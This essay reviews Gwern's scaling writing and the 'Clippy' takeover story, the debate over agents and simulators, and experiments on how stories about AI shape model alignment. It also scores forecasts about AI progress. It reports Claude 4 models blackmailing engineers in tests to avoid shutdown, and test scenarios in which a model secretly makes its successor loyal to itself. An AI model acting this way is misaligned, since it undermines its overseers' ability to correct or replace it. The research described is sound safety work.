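Gwern gave a second argument in "It From Byte", the later appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. If a model has to infer people's intentions to predict what they write, it can also continue the plans of a real or fictional person when given a suitable prompt. Connecting its output to a machine turns those plans into actions. His example was SayCan, in which a language model chose the steps a robot took to fetch a can of Coke. He thought the danger was the same whether or not people called such a system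 an agent.

In the appendix, Gwern also argued that removing human text might not help. Physicists often find it easiest to predict a system by treating it as if it were trying to minimise some quantity, as when a river takes the path that lowers its energy. A network trained on enough different systems might learn this shortcut, and with it a general method for reasoning about goals. Gwern admitted that he could not say how much data this would take, and he doubted that modelling Pluto's orbit alone would do it. This argument is much more speculative than the one from imitation, because a model can use the idea of a goal to predict a river without acquiring any goals, while a model that imitates a planner already produces plans.

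Gwern described GPT-3 as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus, the blogger who had written about GPT-3's prompts, found this as unnatural as calling physics an agent that cares only about running the universe correctly. In Janus's view, such a model is a simulator, which can produce characters with goals, just as physics can produce people, but does not share their goals. An agent that wanted to predict accurately might try to make the world more predictable, while a simulator would have no reason to. Gwern defended the agent description as simpler and more useful. The dispute matters less for safety than it first appears, because on either view a simulated character with access to real machines can do real damage. HQU fits the simulator view at first, when it simulates Clippy, and the agent view later, when its reward estimates turn the role into a lasting policy.

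Late in the story, the narrator insists that Clippy only "fake-thinks" and then adds that the deaths are real. When a reader asked Gwern whether he meant this, he said he was mocking people who dismiss AI as not really thinking. He wrote that if a system can operate fleets of drones without consciousness, then consciousness has no bearing on whether it is safe.

### The dispute over the citations

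nostalgebraist had read many of the cited papers and still could not work out how HQU was built. Was the system that remembered a long history one network, or an evolving population of them? If each network lasted for a single run, its picture of the world should have vanished at the end. And if MoogleBook could afford enormous numbers of networks that clever, why had slightly simpler ones not already taken over? Some citations also seemed to do no work. Grokking, for example, involves a network that has first memorised its data, and nothing in the plot depends on that. nostalgebraist would not have held an ordinary science-fiction novel to this standard, but Gwern had presented the story as grounded in the research.

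Another commenter called the links a Gish gallop, the debating tactic of making more weak arguments than an opponent can answer. As an example, the user LGS said Gwern had cited MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, for the claim that a network can learn to search through possible moves internally, but MuZero's designers had programmed the search explicitly. On this point nostalgebraist sided with Gwern, noting that MuZero trains its network to predict what the search will find, so the network might learn to do some of the searching itself. LGS replied that this was possible but the paper did not show it, and offered to reconsider if the network alone could beat people at Go.

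Defenders answered that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments for one conclusion, while Gwern had made a single argument and given a source for each step. Rob Bensinger also objected to the suggestion of dishonesty, and said a fair critic would check a few references and explain what was wrong with them. The defenders were right that sourcing each step is legitimate, and it makes the story easier to criticise. But most of the sources support individual steps, and nostalgebraist's complaint was about how the steps fit together, so adding more links could not answer it.

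### Training on stories about AI

If reading about Clippy could turn a model into Clippy, reading other stories might prevent it. One of the first LessWrong comments was a mock-scholarly text, apparently written for future models to read. It insisted that an AI was far more likely to become CelestAI, the ruler of a benevolent pony-themed utopia in a fan story. Another reader suggested flooding the internet with plausible stories about friendly AI. Someone else asked Gwern to keep web crawlers away from his page.

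In 2025 the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner discussed the problem in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* and called for experiments. Tice, Radmard and colleagues reported a controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or secretly to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of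 the scenarios, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents did not cover.

| Training text | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result suggests that what people write about AI makes models somewhat worse. Adding more stories of bad behaviour had little further effect, and none on the other scenarios, while adding good examples helped a great deal. After further training as assistants, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved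 AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what Gwern's story would suggest. Each model was trained only once, and the tests involved choosing between two written options, which is very different from escaping onto the internet.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of the same documents and then trained it to reason. The good and bad documents still had the expected effects, though smaller, on similar multiple-choice questions. They made no consistent difference in conversations or when the model acted as an agent. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in test scenarios to avoid being shut down, and the researchers suspected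 that the models were falling back on expectations about AI learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that good stories can help, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail.

Later training can also undo such lessons quickly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model to follow a charter rather than maximise profit when assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the examples favoured profit instead, it did so only 13 per cent of the time, although it still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

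AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that characters from pretraining will matter less as developers devote more compute to later training. This is reason to doubt that reading about Clippy would be enough on its own. But in Gwern's story, the rewards and the reading push HQU in the same direction, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

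## Effect on expectations of AGI, and the record of the forecasts, 2020 to 2026

In *Gwern Branwen*, Dwarkesh Patel (2024) told his podcast audience that Gwern had "deeply influenced the people building AGI", but named none of them. The claim is hard to check because GPT-3 itself changed many people's expectations in the summer of 2020, and anyone who came to believe in scaling that year could have done so without reading Gwern.

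### Evidence of influence

OpenAI's researchers had measured the scaling laws by January 2020, before Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3, so they did not get the idea from him. In the essay he credits Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two of OpenAI's senior researchers at the time, with believing in scaling when their rivals did not.

The idea was also much older than OpenAI. Gwern recalls in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, his own copy of the transcript, that he read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s. They argued that the right algorithms would turn up once computers were powerful enough, which he at first dismissed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, updated their extrapolations on his blog and expected a first generalist system around 2019 and AGI by 2030. Gwern's doubts faded as neural networks kept succeeding at new tasks,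 and he treated GPT-3 as the crucial test. He says he wrote the essay because he was angry at people on Twitter who thought GPT-3 showed how badly scaling worked.

The clearest case of Gwern affecting someone's timeline is that of the blogger phylliidadev, who predicted on Facebook in 2020 that AGI was one to three years away. It did not arrive in that time. In *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, phylliidadev (2023) recalls that Gwern's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence "seemed solid" at the time. People would say GPT-3 could not do something, and then somebody would find a prompt that made it work. If every failure might be due to the prompt, it is easy to conclude that very little is missing.

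Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher at Google, is a more typical case. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) moved the date by which he gave AGI a 10 per cent chance from 2045 to 2035, and the 50 per cent date from 2050 to 2045, but left the 90 per cent date at 2070. Irpan (2024) explained that he had moved the dates mostly because the scaling hypothesis had shown "real weight behind it". Gwern had argued for that hypothesis under the same name, so influence is plausible. But Irpan's stated reason was the success of larger models, which he could see for himself.

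There is better evidence that Gwern affected how people argued. In a post that set out and criticised the case for expecting AGI from language models, nostalgebraist named Gwern as one of the people who had made it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised the essay in his newsletter in July 2021, more than a year after it appeared. Shah (2021) inferred that safety researchers may learn little about a system by studying its reward function if the training data shape it more than the training objective does. *AI takeoff story*, a story on LessWrong, imagined a world where the scaling hypothesis was completely right.

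Gwern gave the safety community a name and a standard statement for a position that several laboratories and older writers already held. It is unknown whether he influenced anyone who controlled a large computing budget. In the interview, he himself said that for people without a key role or a job at a leading laboratory, "your influence rounds off to 0", except through writing that future models will be trained on.

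### The takeoff-speeds dispute of November 2021

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Christiano expected gradual progress, visible in ordinary measures such as benchmarks and revenue. Yudkowsky thought the important abilities might appear with almost no warning. Gwern joined the discussion after another participant posted a graph of scores on Penn Treebank, a standard test of predicting newspaper text. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend, and the participant suggested that OpenAI had been good at marketing it. Gwern replied that OpenAI had only posted a paper, without even a tweet, and the participant withdrew the word "marketing".

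He objected mainly that the graph measured the wrong thing. He suspected that the smooth curve was the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate advances, each of which stalls, rises quickly and levels off. No one can tell from the score alone that a model will be useful at 0.80 bits per character when one at 0.90 is largely useless. He listed questions that no one could answer from the curve: at what loss a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, when it would start learning from examples, and how much money the next small improvement would earn.

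Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to Yudkowsky's picture, and that the jumps Gwern described seemed to be "basically measurement artifacts". For instance, a test that gives credit only for perfect answers will show no progress while a model's answers get steadily closer to correct. He offered to forecast any benchmark or economic quantity the other side chose, and complained that they would not commit to anything. Yudkowsky did make one guess, that a model of GPT-3's size could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if someone found the right way to train it. Christiano said this would not surprise him either, so it was no use as a bet.

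Gwern also challenged his opponents to find anyone who in 2018 had predicted what models of a given size would do. A LessWrong user had come fairly close in March 2019, a month after GPT-2, by forecasting that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, trained on about 400 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. But the user also expected it to generate pictures and to reach 70 per cent of human performance on its tasks. Gwern was making roughly this point, that the size of the next model was easier to guess than its abilities.

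The disagreement affects how much warning people would get before a model could do something dangerous. On Christiano's view, anyone who tracks the right measures should notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak. On Gwern's view, a developer could watch the loss fall exactly as predicted and still be surprised by what the model can do.

Both can be right, depending on how far apart the models are. Suppose a model's success rate at some dangerous task rises from 10 to 90 per cent as its training compute grows tenfold. If developers quadruple their compute every year and test each model, the rise takes about 20 months (log 10 / log 4 = 1.66 years), and they see partial successes on the way. If a developer multiplies compute by a hundred between one model and the next, there may be no intermediate model to test. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was about that large. One participant gave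 the example of GPT-3's arithmetic, which may have improved smoothly with scale even though a single jump in size took it halfway up the curve.

The gradual view also depends on people choosing the right measure beforehand and extrapolating it correctly. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he reported that they had reached 94 per cent by September. His prediction was too low even though he had been more bullish than most forecasters and the test was public, with a published history of scores.

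### Forecasts about the laboratories

Gwern thought that a lack of conviction was the main thing holding AI back in 2020. There was already a hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power existed than anyone was using for AI. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, and thought a model with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which Google could easily afford. But he considered its Google Brain laboratory too practical for such a gamble, and he expected DeepMind to spend another decade or two working out the components of a brain one at a time.

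Gwern looked right for a while, as no other dense model had more than 17 billion parameters five months after GPT-3 appeared. (A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, whereas a mixture of experts sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network.) In July 2021 he wrote that GPT-3 had cost as much as an ordinary corporate research budget would cover, and that nobody at the relevant companies believed in scaling enough to spend much more. He compared the sum required to a tenth of the cost of a failed drug.

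DeepMind announced the larger Gopher that December, and Google followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's compute. By May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern was describing both laboratories as prioritising scaling. The essay also contains his largest set of forecasts, nominally for the next two years.

| Written | Forecast | Outcome |
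|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Google Brain and DeepMind lack the conviction to scale | Right for about 18 months, then wrong |
| 2020 | An arms race is unlikely | Wrong |
| July 2021 | Nobody is willing to go far beyond GPT-3 | Wrong within a year |
| May 2022 | Large firms will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Wrong within a year |
| May 2022 | No dense transformer will have more parameters than PaLM | Right through 2024, among models of published size |
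| May 2022 | Video generation will fall next | Right; OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024 |
| May 2022 | Mathematics may be near a sudden advance | Right, but later than the two years |
| May 2022 | Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Mostly wrong |

The fourth of these was the worst miss. Gwern expected the giants to keep their models behind the scenes, ranking search results and answering questions, while start-ups built the striking applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by March 2023 both Microsoft and Google had released their own public chatbots. In a later note he calls this "the most important wrong prediction". He does not feel bad about it, because he thinks ChatGPT was a Sputnik moment and that such moments are impossible to predict.

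Nobody could have named the product or the month, but Gwern could have given a probability that some organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, since he had raised the question himself in 2020. Fear of bad publicity would also restrain the large firms only until a competitor took the risk, and he expected start-ups to take it.

His doubts about an arms race have held up just as badly. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, but no reasonable adjustment would make it consistent with the indifference Gwern described. In a hindsight note from October 2025, he answered "Roughly, yes" to a question about both whether GPT-3 would start an arms race and what kind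 of models would follow. The summary at the top of the same page still says an arms race is unlikely.

### Forecasts about the technology

Gwern's technical forecasts were more accurate. He expected the new scaling results from DeepMind to stop the growth in dense models, and developers did turn to more data and to mixtures of experts. He argued that video needed only more computing power and engineering, and within the two years Sora produced convincing clips up to a minute long. He was less accurate about self-driving. He thought that cars could not carry large enough models and that established companies were too cautious to replace their systems, but Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023 and by May 2024 was providing more than 50,000 paid trips a week across its cities.

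Under "Wildcards", the essay introduces with "Perhaps" the idea that automated theorem proving might be close to a phase transition. Gwern reasoned that models were getting good at code and at working through problems in steps, that they could be combined with search, and that computers can check formal proofs. Nothing so dramatic had happened by May 2024, but many open problems were resolved in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Some of the results fit Gwern's reasoning closely. For example, OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture passed the proof checker Lean. In his later notes, though, Gwern decided that the real wildcard had been ChatGPT.

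Those notes are useful, but he is assessing his own work. He is frank in some of them. For example, he had expected the largest vision models to become resistant to images designed to fool them, and in 2025 he wrote that this is unproven and that researchers have abandoned the question. Other notes are generous to him. In 2022 he doubted that mixtures of experts were the right approach, and he later wrote that they were not, because designs have since moved to many small experts. But DeepSeek-V3, a leading model of that newer type, still picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so a less friendly assessor would say that the approach succeeded after some redesign.

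Gwern's forecasts are also hard to score because almost none has a probability. He ends the essay by saying that most of what readers are imagining will happen within 10 to 20 years but not within two, which, taken literally, gives him a defense whether progress is fast or slow. In 2020 he had mocked respectable experts for never making falsifiable numerical predictions, but he rarely made any himself apart from his extrapolation of the loss.

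Even so, Gwern judged what the technology could do much better than what companies would do with it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* found a similar pattern in a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, later an OpenAI researcher. It found that his specific technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society, and that his view of capabilities was, if anything, too cautious.

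### Comparison with other forecasters

Gwern had said in 2020 that AI researchers had no coherent model of progress and learned nothing from failed predictions. Surveys of researchers partly support him. Scott Alexander's table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the researchers' forecasts with what happened. They had expected that in 2026 AI would give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, and it did so in 2022. But they got the year right for winning at poker and for writing a high-school history essay, so they were not simply guessing. Todd scored more recent forecasts, covering 18 months, and found that AI experts expected slower progress than occurred but were more accurate than the public and professional forecasters, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

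A few months after Gwern's essay, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a more formal approach and tried to estimate when AI would transform the economy by comparing it with biology. Her "biological anchors" were guesses at how much computation it would take to train such a system, ranging from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to the computation involved in evolving one. She combined them with assumptions about hardware prices, better algorithms and willingness to spend, and got a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

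Gwern published no such distribution in 2020. In the interview he said that until about 2012 he had expected AGI sometime after 2050, and that his expected date had since moved two years earlier every year. Starting from 2055 in 2012, that gives 2039 in 2020 and 2031 in 2024, when he was using 2028 to plan his own life. So his date in 2020 was probably about a decade earlier than Cotra's, and her revision brought hers closer to his. However, this comparison relies on his memory, whereas she wrote her forecast down at the time. Readers can also go through her assumptions to find the one that made her date too late, but Gwern gave only a number, without assumptions they could examine.

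At the top of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern now directs readers to two later works, including *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, the essay extrapolates trends in compute, spending and algorithms to AGI by about 2027, with vastly superhuman systems about a year later. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's major predictions against the evidence of mid-2026. It found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge.

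The other is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which AI takes over AI research. Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander included discussion of an intelligence explosion, a race with China and a point in mid-2027 where the story branches. Gwern's readers would recognize these ideas, but his links show only that he recommends these works. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, where they could have learned to extrapolate from compute without his help.
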